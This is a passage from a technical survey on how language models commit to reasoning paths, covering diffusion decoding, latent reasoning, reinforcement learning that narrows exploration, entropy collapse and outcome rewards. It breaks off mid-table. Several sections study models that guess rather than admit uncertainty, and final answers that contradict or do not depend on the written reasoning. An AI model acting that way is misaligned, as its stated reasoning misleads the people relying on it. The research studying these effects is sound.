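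The most direct comparison favors writing from left to right. *The Flexibility Trap* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same diffusion models writing from left to right and in flexible order. With one attempt at each problem, flexible order was often as good or better, but with many attempts the models solved more problems from left to right. After 1,024 attempts at each problem in a programming benchmark, LLaDA had solved 21.3% of the problems only when writing from left to right and 0.6% only when writing in flexible order.

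Ni and colleagues traced the difference to words such as "Therefore" and "Since", where an argument can go in several directions. In flexible order, the model skipped these words and filled in easier text further on, which largely settled the direction before it returned to them. Writing from left to right made it choose while several directions were still open, so repeated attempts varied more. The experiment counts against the idea that left-to-right writing narrows a model's options, but it doesn't show that the model corrects itself better within any single trace.

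### Reasoning without words

Latent reasoning models do their intermediate work in internal activations instead of text, so they have no written words to stay consistent with. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studied Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly. It was trained with varying numbers of passes, so it can answer after any of them. Cui and Ye gave it 260 four-choice questions and recorded its preferred option after each of 30 passes.

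A reversal was counted when one option led for at least three passes in a row, a different option later led for at least three, and that second option became the final answer. Reversals occurred in 32% of instances, and accuracy was 34% higher in those instances than in the rest. The final answer was correct in 52% of reversals. The 34% is probably a relative increase, which would put accuracy without a reversal at about 39%. If it were a difference of 34 percentage points, accuracy without a reversal would be about 18%, worse than guessing.

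In 72% of reversals, the option that the model abandoned was the wrong one closest in meaning to the question. When asked what starfish are classified as, the model first favored "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm". Cui and Ye compare the 72% with a chance rate of 25%, but their breakdown covers only the three wrong options, so 33% is a fairer baseline. The observed rate is still more than twice that, which suggests that the model often starts with a superficial match and then corrects it. However, the higher accuracy doesn't prove that reversing helped, because the model may reverse more often on questions it can answer.

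The study provides no evidence that models revise more when they reason without words. Its 32% matches the rate that Datta and colleagues found for a model that reasons in text, but the two measures are too different for the match to mean much. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models reasoning in text rarely depart from the first answer they propose. Its count starts later, once the model has written a candidate answer, so it misses earlier revisions.

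It is also harder to define when a latent model has settled on an answer. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied yes-or-no questions that two kinds of latent model answered differently on repeated runs. Scoring the two answers in a fixed template put one well ahead from the early steps, but probing the internal activations in another way showed substantial support for both until the last step. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) offers a theoretical reason to expect latent reasoning to keep more options open than text does, though those options help only if the model can still act on them.

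### Several paths at once

A model can also depend less on a single opening by writing several. *ParaThinker* (2025) uses the term "tunnel vision" for lock-in caused by the first few tokens of a trace. To reduce it, *ParaThinker* fine-tuned models on multiple reasoning paths from a teacher model, each marked with its own token, so that the models learned to write independent paths in parallel. Small models trained this way outperformed much larger ones that wrote a single path. Some of that gain may come from making more attempts rather than from differences in approach between them.

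Training a model to branch doesn't guarantee that the branches will differ. *Parallel-R1* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach a model to open parallel paths within a trace. Early in training, the model branched near the start of the trace to explore. Later it branched near the end, mostly to check a solution it had already reached by a single path. *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity* (2026) examined 1,156 pairs of paths from a reproduction of this model and found that 61.8% were near-duplicates, with similarity scores of at least 0.9. Some overlap is natural when a problem has only one sensible method, but the paper concludes that the model had learned to paraphrase solutions that earned a reward instead of looking for different ones.

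## How does reinforcement learning narrow the paths a model tries?

Reinforcement learning lets a model practice on its own text, but the model learns only from the attempts it samples, and each update changes which attempts it will sample next. An approach that does badly in a few early samples can become so rare that the model hardly ever tries it again.

### How luck can remove a good approach

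Suppose a model can try approach A or B on a problem, chooses each half the time, and succeeds half the time with either. It samples a group of eight traces, four of each kind. By chance, three A traces succeed but only one B trace does. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so GRPO gives each correct trace an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1.

| Approach | Correct traces | Wrong traces | Net advantage |
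|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| B | 1 | 3 | −2 |

The update makes A more likely and B less likely, even though they are equally good. By chance, one approach does better than the other in 73% of groups with four attempts at each.

Over many groups, chance favors B as often as A, so the average shift is zero. Within a single training run, though, the shifts may not cancel, and they get smaller as one approach becomes rare. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so a group of eight A traces doesn't change the balance between A and B, however many of them succeed. If B's share has fallen to 5%, 66% of groups contain no B trace, and at 1%, 92% contain none. A run that has drifted toward A therefore tends to stay there.

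Real differences in quality between attempts also drive this loop. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, describes how it works. Training reinforces successful attempts, which concentrates the model's probabilities. The model then explores less and finds fewer new successes, so the next round reinforces a narrower set.

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng et al., 2025) proved that two biases in reinforcement learning favor correct solutions the model already preferred. These solutions are more likely to be sampled, and so to be reinforced at all (selection bias), and their probability then rises more than that of other correct solutions (reinforcement bias).

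The mix of correct solutions narrows because of selection bias, which exists only because the model samples a few traces instead of all of them. Reinforcement bias does not narrow the mix by itself. If training doubles the probability of every correct solution, one at 30% rises to 60% and one at 3% rises to 6%, so the first is still ten times as likely. Gai and colleagues' measure of variety would not change either.

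### Why entropy falls

Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, traced the fall in policy entropy to the relation between a token's probability and its advantage. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, state their result for a simplified model whose probabilities at each position can change independently:

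$$\Delta H(s) \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\log p_a,\ p_a A_a)$$

Here $s$ is the text so far, $p_a$ the probability of token $a$, $A_a$ its advantage and $\eta$ the size of the update. When the likely tokens also have high advantages, the covariance is positive and entropy falls.

Suppose one token, with probability 0.8, leads to approach A and another, with probability 0.2, leads to B. If A has done better, with advantages of +0.25 for A and −1 for B, the covariance is 0.089 and entropy falls by about 0.089$\eta$. If B has done better, with advantages of −0.25 for A and +1 for B, entropy rises by the same amount. Once a model is fairly good at a task, its likely tokens usually lead to right answers, so entropy falls overall.

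Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, sort the possible updates into four kinds.

| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| In a correct trace | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| In a wrong trace | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

Training only on correct traces made entropy collapse quickly, while training only on wrong ones left it high. Jin and colleagues likewise found that tokens with positive advantages cause most of the collapse.

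Tests of how well the covariance formula predicts changes in entropy have given mixed results. Hao and colleagues compared its predictions with the actual changes during GRPO training of three models and found rank correlations of only 0.04 to 0.08. Their own formula, which also accounts for the token's current entropy and for limits on the update, reached 0.61 to 0.72. By contrast, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) report in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* that covariance predicted the direction of change in 42 of 44 intervals between saved versions of their models. The two tests used different inputs to the formula. Yu and colleagues appear to have used the change in the model's token scores from one saved version to the next, which mainly checks the mathematics connecting scores to entropy. Hao and colleagues tested whether advantages predict the change, which is a harder test and closer to Cui and colleagues'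 causal claim.

Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve relating reward $R$ to entropy $H$:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between models and training sets. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.7$, reward would rise from 0.43 at an entropy of 1 to a ceiling of 0.60 at an entropy of 0. On this account, a model's performance improves as its entropy falls and stops improving when its entropy reaches 0.

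That curve is better read as a description of ordinary training than as a limit on what training can achieve. Jin and colleagues added a bonus that applied whenever entropy dropped below its starting level. Entropy then stayed near that level, while accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems kept rising and passed that of the model whose entropy had collapsed.

### Forking tokens

At most positions in a reasoning trace, the next token is nearly certain (low entropy) because it finishes a word or phrase. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* reports that the few high-entropy tokens mostly connect one part of the reasoning to the next. Researchers call these forking tokens because the reasoning can go several ways from them. Examples include "Therefore" and "Since", which diffusion models skipped when they wrote in flexible order.

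*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) tested the importance of high-entropy tokens by applying reinforcement learning to only some of the tokens in each trace. Across six benchmarks, training on the 20% with the highest entropy worked as well as training on all of them, and sometimes better. Training on the other 80% gave much worse results and considerably reduced overall entropy. The experiment shows that the useful learning happens at the high-entropy tokens, where a poor update could also remove an alternative.

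Many of these choices come early. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* compared a small base model with a stronger reasoning model word by word, as each continued the same partial answers. About 8% of the words accounted for most of the difference between them. These words tended to come near the start, where the approach to the problem was being set and the next word was least certain.

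### Changing the limits on each update

One common remedy changes a safety limit in GRPO called clipping. The algorithm divides a token's new probability by its old one, and the token stops contributing to the update once this ratio leaves a set range, usually 0.8 to 1.2. In a correct trace, a token with probability 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can never reach it because its probability cannot exceed 1. The upper limit therefore mainly restricts unlikely tokens in correct traces, which are the tokens whose reinforcement raises entropy.

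The training method DAPO introduced asymmetric clipping, which raises only the upper limit, to 1.28. After ten updates at this limit, a rare token could be about twelve times as likely as before, instead of six times. Jin and colleagues found that with this setting, the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose instead of collapsing. Loosening the lower limit made the collapse worse, because unlikely tokens in wrong traces could then lose more probability at each update.

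More entropy can help or hurt. When Gai and colleagues added a general entropy bonus to GRPO, pass@8 rose by 3.4% on an arithmetic puzzle with an average of 15.7 correct solutions per problem, but fell by 9.0% on a logic puzzle with an average of 1.5. Such a bonus spreads probability over wrong solutions as well as right ones, which does more harm than good when there are few right ones.

The less likely a trace was, the more differential smoothing rewards it if it is correct and penalizes it if it is wrong. Other researchers use pass@k itself as the training objective.

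### Does a trained model solve fewer problems?

If training removes approaches that work, a trained model should gain less from repeated attempts than the base model it started from. Yue and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, which Rath and colleagues summarize. Across six reinforcement learning algorithms and several model families, the trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them after tens to hundreds of attempts. Sampling the trained model at a higher temperature, which spreads its probability over more tokens, narrowed the gap. The gap remained even when the two models' entropies matched, so low entropy cannot be the whole explanation.

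Gai and colleagues extended the comparison much further. The table shows how many percentage points each trained model gained or lost relative to its base model.

| Attempts ($k$) | GRPO | Differential smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.49 | +12.73 |
| 128 | +10.25 | +9.81 |
| 1,024 | +5.14 | +6.81 |
| 2,048 | +0.71 | +3.98 |
| 3,072 | −1.44 | +2.67 |
| 8,192 | −3.80 | +1.60 |

The GRPO model fell behind only after more than 2,000 attempts, far later than in Yue and colleagues' experiments. The number of attempts at which narrowing shows up varies between experiments, and it can be much lower. Ba and colleagues trained three small models on grade-school math and compared each with its base model on several benchmarks. In 15 of 18 comparisons, the GRPO model was already behind at both 16 and 32 attempts.

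The choice of $k$ matters so much because of problems that the base model almost never solves. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, its pass@10 is 1%, but its pass@8,192 is above 99.9%. If training cuts the success rate to one in 100,000, pass@8,192 drops to 8%, while pass@10 falls by less than a percentage point.

The best-known contrary result comes from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which found no consistent loss of variety in three models trained with reinforcement learning. This result is limited because the study tested only 1, 5 and 10 attempts. The three models also started from distilled models that had already learned from reasoning traces, so the comparison leaves out any effect distillation had on variety.

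They write that pass@k fell only when pass@1 also fell, but their figures include exceptions. On the 2024 AIME problems, the model II-Thought gained 2.5 points at one attempt and lost 3.6 at ten. On the AMC, a different competition, DeepScaleR gained 6.1 and lost 1.7. These sets have 30 and 40 problems, so each loss amounts to about one problem and could be noise. The results don't confirm narrowing, and they are only weak evidence against it at large $k$.

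### Why rarely solved problems drop out

Two accounts from 2026 explain how training on some problems can damage others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out how little a model has left to gain on a problem it has solved even once. If one of eight traces is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and

$$\text{pass@}256 = 1 - (7/8)^{256} \approx 1$$

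When a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its true success rate may be well below 1/8, since one success can be lucky. But even at a true rate of 1%, the model has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). Further training on that problem can therefore make the model succeed more often per attempt, but can hardly raise its pass@256. The training still concentrates probability on whichever solutions the model samples most.

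Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on a set of math problems. The share of problems it solved on at least seven of eight attempts grew from 16.0% to 64.3%, so most of the later training went to problems it had nearly mastered. Between the fifth epoch and the last, its average pass@1 (the share of problems solved in a single attempt) on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 (the share solved at least once in 256 attempts) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

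A model can learn to solve new problems even as the total number it can solve falls. Chen and colleagues followed individual problems and found that some which the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, while a larger number went from solvable to unsolvable. The decline that Yue and colleagues reported therefore does not prove that reinforcement learning teaches nothing new.

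Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, looks at the problems that drop out. In Zhou's model, the base model attacks a problem in a correct way with probability $w$ and in a wrong way otherwise. A group of eight contains no correct trace with probability

$$(1-w)^8$$

which is 43% if $w$ is 0.10, 92% if it is 0.01 and 98% if it is 0.002. At 0.002, a model that meets the problem 20 times during training has only a 27% chance of ever sampling a correct trace.

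When every sampled answer in a group fails, all the advantages are zero, so the group does not directly reward the wrong approach. But the model uses the same parameters for every problem, so updates from easier problems still sharpen its preferences on harder ones. The model may stop sampling the correct approach before it has sampled it often enough to reinforce it. Zhou calls this commitment to the wrong mode. The formal model assumes this commitment and derives its effect on pass@k, so evidence that it happens has to come from experiments. In tests with three random seeds, GRPO training made the model lose the ability to solve some problems that the base model could solve only occasionally.

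The two accounts agree that the damage occurs on problems the model has not solved, but they recommend opposite ways to protect alternative paths on those problems. Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, which raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This presumably worked because their reward for a wrong trace was −1, so the update could push the model away from its usual failures even when every trace failed. Zhou instead withheld ordinary training from problems that the base model had failed eight times, and penalized the model for moving away from its original mix of paths on them. This improved both pass@1 and success over many attempts compared with ordinary GRPO.

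Rewarding correct answers does not necessarily narrow the paths a model tries. Ba and colleagues also trained models with evolution strategies, which make random changes to a model's parameters, score each altered copy and move toward the changes that scored well. The reward was still based on checking answers, but average performance rose above the base model's at 1, 16 and 32 attempts. GRPO produced larger gains than evolution strategies at one attempt.

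### Fewer strategies or more uniform wording?

A fall in entropy may mean that a model has dropped whole strategies, or only that it now words each strategy in a more uniform way. Yu and colleagues separate these for traces that reach the right answer by valid reasoning. If $Y$ is the full text of such a trace and $Z$ the strategy it uses, then

$$H(Y) = H(Z) + \mathbb{E}_Z\left[H(Y \mid Z)\right]$$

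The first term on the right measures variety of strategy, and the second measures variety in how the model writes out a given strategy. The first is easier to interpret as an effective number of strategies, $e^{H(Z)}$. A model that uses three strategies 50%, 30% and 20% of the time has an effective number of 2.8. If training changes the shares to 70%, 20% and 10%, the number falls to 2.2, and the model keeps 80% of its original variety.

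Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six versions of RLVR. All six modestly reduced the variety of strategies the models used. GRPO retained 94.2% of that variety in the smaller model and 89.6% in the larger. A variant called GTPO retained 83.7% and 85.9%, even though it drove token entropy close to zero early in training.

Some of the fall in entropy may come from higher accuracy rather than narrowing. In all 12 trained models, wrong traces had higher token entropy than correct ones. If wrong traces average 0.5 and correct ones 0.3, raising accuracy from 40% to 70% lowers overall entropy from 0.42 to 0.36, even if the average for each kind stays the same.

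Methods that kept more strategies also tended to have higher pass@64, as we would expect if the lost strategies had been solving problems. But the comparison covers only five or six methods at each model size, with one training run each. Yu and colleagues did not measure variety of wording, so they cannot tell how much of the lost entropy comes from less varied wording.

Rath and colleagues roughly measured this narrowing. They trained a small model on grade-school problems and counted distinct three-word sequences among its correct solutions. By this measure, solutions were 15% less varied after GRPO than after fine-tuning on the model's own shortest correct answers, and the gap hardly changed when they cut all solutions to the same length. There was no reliable difference between the two methods in pass@8 or pass@32. Whether GRPO raises or lowers token entropy also depends on the setting.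 Rath and colleagues cite work by Kim and others in which GRPO raised it in two distilled models.

### Does a narrower model also revise less?

All of this evidence comes from comparing separate traces, whereas premature commitment happens within a single trace. Narrowing and premature commitment can each occur without the other, so evidence of narrowing is not enough to show that a model commits prematurely.

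Suppose approach A fails on a problem and approach B works. One model always begins with A, runs into a contradiction and switches to B. Another picks A or B at random and never switches.

| Behavior | Variety across traces | Revision within a trace | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries A, then switches to B | None | Always | 1 | 1 |
| Picks A or B and keeps it | High | Never | 0.5 | 0.996 |

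The model whose traces are all alike is the one that revises. Low entropy doesn't rule out revision either, because entropy measures uncertainty about the next token given the text so far. Once the sock trace contains "3/10, not 9/25", a model with very low entropy might be almost certain to drop 9/25 or to keep it.

Reinforcement learning could still affect both. Suppose a model seldom writes "wait" after a contradiction. Hao and colleagues' scheme makes the word more likely when a trace containing it is correct, and even less likely when the trace is wrong. Training would then encourage or discourage revision depending on how often the sampled revisions end in a right answer, and a fall in average entropy doesn't show which.

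Overconfidence may also link this narrowing to premature commitment. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO raised the average probability a model assigned to the tokens in its own responses, including wrong ones, and narrowed the gap in probability between right and wrong responses. Both effects were stronger when entropy fell further. A model that assigns higher probability to its wrong text may be less likely to recheck it. But the probabilities were averaged over whole responses, and they don't show what the model did after making an error.

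*Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) comes closer, because it restarts traces partway through. For each of two Qwen3 base models, it used 20 moderately difficult math problems and drew 64 new continuations from just before a passage of high or low entropy. Successes that depended on a high-entropy passage were harder to repeat, while failures there still had alternatives available. However, the experiment itself returned the model to the earlier point, as did the restarts from just before a wrong commitment in *Thinking Traps*. These tests show that another route existed, but a model that has already written the wrong passage must recover with that passage still in its context.

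Research on entropy collapse mostly concerns separate attempts at a problem. Jang, Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Bunch*, found that controlling entropy at very few tokens was enough to preserve varied reasoning and the benefit of extra computation when answering. Ba and colleagues cite them for the link between entropy collapse and smaller gains from repeated sampling. This link supports the claim that reinforcement learning narrows the paths a model tries, but it is not evidence that a model revises less within a single trace. A direct test would train copies of one model with different entropy bonuses, give them all the same wrong opening and count how often each abandons it.

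## Does rewarding only the final answer encourage deciding first and reasoning afterwards?

If a model guessed 3/10 for the sock problem in its first sentence and then wrote a page of irrelevant arithmetic, it would get the same outcome reward as a model that worked the answer out. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior is rewarded, so it may teach models to pick an answer first and then justify it. The strength of this effect depends on how often picking first succeeds.

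### What the reward leaves out

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or missing one. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure therefore scores higher on average than an equally knowledgeable model that admits it doesn't know. RLVR normally uses the same scale, so it also favors guessing. This explains why a model answers without good grounds, but not why it decides early, because it could keep several approaches open until its last line and then guess.

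Guessing is most likely to be rewarded on multiple-choice questions, where a random pick among four options is right a quarter of the time. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) separates the chance of a reward from valid reasoning from the chance of a reward from flawed reasoning that happens to pick the right option. Adding options lowers the second chance only if the new options are plausible. When the wrong options are easy to rule out, flawed reasoning still reaches the right one, and training reinforces that reasoning.

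An outcome reward also gives every token in a trace the same credit, so training on the sock trace would lower the probability of the sentence where the model finds 3/10 as well as the one where it dismisses it. In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue that this discourages exploration, since a good idea gets no reward unless the model also reaches the right answer. Models then fall back on approaches that have already been rewarded.

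It is hard to identify which tokens caused a wrong answer. *ACPO* (Xie, You and colleagues, 2026) paired right and wrong traces for the same AIME problems and marked the first real error in each wrong one. Entropy was similar in both traces up to the error, then rose in the wrong ones. A method that penalizes the tokens the model was most uncertain about would therefore penalize the text after the error more than the error itself. ACPO's method instead gives larger penalties to tokens the model was confident about in failed traces, and larger rewards to tokens it was uncertain about in successful ones. This outperformed ordinary outcome-reward training in mathematics and coding.

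The reward also gives no direct credit for keeping an alternative open. A trace that tests two approaches gets the same reward as one that tests only the first, as long as both reach the right answer. Testing the second approach therefore raises the reward only when it turns a wrong answer into a right one. But if that happens often enough, an outcome reward does encourage testing alternatives.

### Sound reasoning wins more often

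This is the main counterargument, and Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, state it as a theorem. Suppose a share $p_c$ of a model's traces contain sound reasoning. Sound traces reach the right answer with probability $\alpha$ and flawed ones with probability $\beta$. In a large group, the average GRPO advantages are

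$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{A} \mid \text{sound}] = \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat{A} \mid \text{flawed}] = \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If 20% of traces are sound, and sound traces succeed 90% of the time against 30% for flawed ones, the averages are +0.97 and −0.24. A flawed trace that gets lucky still receives +1.17, exactly what a successful sound trace receives, but most flawed traces fail and receive −0.85. Over many samples, training favors sound reasoning.

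The same formulas apply if we replace "sound" and "flawed" with "reasons first" and "decides first". Training then discourages deciding first whenever reasoning first succeeds more often. If the two succeed equally often, both averages are zero and training favors neither. If an early guess is more reliable than the model's reasoning, training favors the guess. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption, $\alpha > \beta$, can fail when a model has biases that happen to produce right answers.

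They tested the theory on a 32-billion-parameter model, using a smaller model to judge whether each trace was sound. When they counted only right answers with sound reasoning, the trained model outperformed its base model on two years of AIME problems, even with 1,024 attempts. The advantage was less clear on two easier sets and absent on a third, which contained many physics problems. During training, the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps. After 180 steps, many right answers to easy questions still had flawed reasoning, but the reward could do little more to correct it because the model already answered most of those questions correctly every time.

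*Prioritizing the Best* (2026), however, found that on questions that combine images and text, outcome-reward training made more answers correct but did not raise the share that were both correct and consistent with the trace. That share was 47.4% after ordinary training and 54.7% when the reward also ranked the correct traces in a group by quality.

These studies judge the quality of the written reasoning, which doesn't show when the model chose its answer, because a model that has the correct answer from the start can still write a flawless derivation of it.

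### Does the answer depend on the trace?

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this more directly. They cut each trace after every token $k$ and recorded the probability $p_k$ that the model gave to the answer it eventually chose. The causal importance of the reasoning is the average distance between these probabilities and the final one, $p_T$:

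$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k,\ p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A score near zero means the model was about as likely to give its answer before the reasoning as after it.

Qwen2.5-3B was trained with an outcome reward on 40 tasks, including algebra, logic puzzles and matrix manipulation. The score fell on 19 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. On one matrix task, accuracy improved while the reasoning traces shrank to vague plans, with none of the operations worked out.

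The reward may have favored neither early nor late decisions on such tasks. Yu and colleagues also trained the model to answer directly, without any reasoning. On tasks where the trained model's reasoning had little influence on its answer and gave an outside reader little basis for working out the answer, direct answering was about five percentage points more accurate on average. On the other tasks, training with reasoning was 18 points better. If a model can learn to solve a task without writing out its reasoning, it gains nothing by writing before it decides, so its early answer is not premature.

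On some tasks, though, the model seems to have missed reasoning that would have helped. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks with causal-importance scores near zero. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by a stronger model, without the final answers. Using 64 examples raised the score after reinforcement learning from about 0.05 to 0.4, and larger sets raised final accuracy from about 30% to between 50% and 63%. The examples also showed the model how to do each task, so the gain in accuracy may not have come from deciding later. When the researchers instead added the causal-importance score to the reward, the answer depended more on the trace, but accuracy stayed about the same.

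### Confidence that starts high

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, give the most detailed account of how outcome rewards might produce early commitment. They force the model to answer at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of the reasoning trace, and sample several answers at each. They define the model's confidence at each point as the share of sampled answers that match its final answer, and the eleven values form a confidence trajectory.

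The traces came from two 32-billion-parameter models. Each trace was classified by the Spearman rank correlation $\rho$ between confidence and position in the trace, which is 1 if confidence rises at every step and near 0 if there is no trend. Traces with $\rho$ below 0.4 count as prematurely confident, and the rest as progressively confident. Another language model then checked each trace for flaws such as contradictions and unsupported claims.

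| Benchmark | Flaws per trace, premature | Flaws per trace, progressive |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| LSAT (legal reasoning) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| MuSR (puzzles told as stories) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

The difference is large only on CSQA. On MuSR it is small enough to reverse at some other thresholds. The pattern also appears among CSQA traces with right answers. With the threshold at 0.5, 12.5% of the prematurely confident ones contained a flaw, compared with 3.7% of the others.

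The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the reasoning before it. On a CSQA question about what committing murder could prevent someone from doing, the model wrote that murder does not prevent a person from going to jail and probably causes it, then chose "go to jail". We would expect this contradiction if the model had fixed its answer before reasoning, and it resembles the end of the sock trace.

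The rank correlation is a rough measure of early commitment because it ignores how high confidence is. A trace whose confidence rises steadily from 90% to 100% gets $\rho = 1$ and counts as progressive. One whose confidence wavers around 30% gets a low $\rho$ and counts as premature, even though the model never settled on an answer. Some of the extra flaws may therefore come from confusion on hard questions. A second measure, which accounts for the size of the changes in confidence, classified more than 87% of traces the same way.

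### What happens during training

Gai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown to study how premature confidence develops. In this puzzle, the player combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. For example, 467, 55 and 524 can make 936 as (467 + 524) − 55. In some runs, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and gave little more than a final equation.

The researchers took a model that had stopped writing explanations during training, asked it to explain its thinking, and compared it with a model that had kept its long traces. On 100 problems, the first was right 59% of the time and made 169 reasoning errors, while the second was right 98% of the time and made 2. Only 45% of the first model's traces were progressively confident, against 76% of the second's. The first model's explanations were poor, but being asked for them may itself have made it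 less accurate, since it had been trained out of writing them.

Yu and colleagues also trained a Qwen2.5-3B model on Countdown and found the opposite, that its answers came to depend more on the trace. Differences in difficulty or in the starting model might explain this. The effect of an outcome reward on early commitment can therefore vary even within one puzzle.

### Why hard problems can make it worse

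Gai and colleagues found that hard problems can encourage early commitment, even though a quick guess rarely solves them. They explain this with two quantities. Reasoning utility is how much more accurate a model is when its confidence builds gradually than when it starts high. Reasoning accessibility is how likely the model is to produce traces of the gradual kind early in training, before the reward has shaped it. Utility closely resembles the gap $\alpha - \beta$ in Wen and colleagues' formulas, and accessibility closely resembles the starting share $p_c$.

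Suppose gradual reasoning solves a hard problem half the time and an early guess solves it 5% of the time, so gradual reasoning has high utility. If only 1% of traces reason gradually, a group of eight contains on average 0.04 successes from reasoning and 0.40 from guessing, and training reinforces about ten lucky guesses for every reasoned success. If 20% of traces reasoned gradually, reasoned successes would outnumber lucky guesses by 2.5 to 1. Wen and colleagues' theorem still favors reasoning when only 1% of traces are gradual, but it assumes groups large enough to include gradual traces, and most groups of eight would contain none.

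Gai and colleagues estimated utility by comparing the accuracy of two models, one trained with a bonus for gradual confidence and the other with a bonus for early confidence. They measured accessibility from an early stage of training. As Countdown got harder, accessibility fell steadily. Utility rose at first but fell on the hardest version, where the model failed whichever way it reasoned.

Two comparisons suggest that utility and accessibility each matter separately. In each comparison, two versions were similar on one quantity, and the version that was higher on the other ended with less premature confidence. The explanation is plausible but lightly tested, since there was only one comparison for each quantity and both used the same puzzle. It would also explain why 64 worked examples made such a difference to Yu and colleagues' model, since the examples made useful reasoning accessible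 to the model before training with the reward began.

Rewarding only the final answer should also encourage a model to try alternatives when it is able to and doing so is useful. *JudgeRLVR* (2026) describes many models increasingly exploring tentative branches and explicitly correcting themselves when they are trained mainly on final answers.

### Rewarding one success in several attempts

A different objective rewards the model if any of $k$ attempts succeeds, which trains it directly for pass@k. The derivative of pass@k with respect to $p$, the model's success rate on a problem, gives the weight that the problem receives in training, relative to training for a single attempt:

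$$w_k(p) = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

With $k = 8$, the weight is 5.6 for a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, 1.1 at 25% and 0.06 at 50%. The objective therefore shifts training effort from problems the model can mostly solve to those it rarely solves. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) developed ways to estimate this gradient from samples, aiming to improve performance on harder problems.

Training for several attempts can also reward a model for keeping more than one approach. Suppose 60% of a set of similar-looking problems need approach A and 40% need approach B, and the model can't tell which is which. Each approach always works on the problems that need it.

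| Share of attempts using A | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.996 |

Training for one attempt favors using A every time, whereas training for eight favors a mixture, which lowers pass@1. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) proves that this drop can occur whenever problems interfere, meaning that an update which helps one problem hurts another. The eight-attempt objective gives extra weight to problems the model rarely solves, so it can push the shared parameters in a direction that lowers average success on a single attempt.

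This incentive applies to the mix of separate traces, not to the reasoning within each one. Barakat and colleagues point out that, for any single problem, the pass@k gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by a number. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) likewise notes that the weight changes uniformly across all tokens and responses for a question. A lucky guess therefore still gets the same reward as a sound derivation, and every sentence in either trace gets the same credit.

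Chen and colleagues score every possible set of $k$ traces by its best member and convert the scores into an advantage for each trace. With two correct traces out of eight and $k = 4$, a correct trace gets +0.52 and a wrong one −0.17. GRPO would give +1.73 and −0.58, so both advantages shrink to 0.30 times their GRPO values. Once five of the eight traces are correct, every set of four contains a success, so every advantage is zero. Training therefore stops concentrating probability on particular solutions to problems that the model already solves in most attempts.

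Chen and colleagues tested this on Enigmata, a collection of logic, arithmetic and other puzzles, with two sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Training | 7B, pass@1 | 7B, pass@k | 32B, pass@1 | 32B, pass@k |
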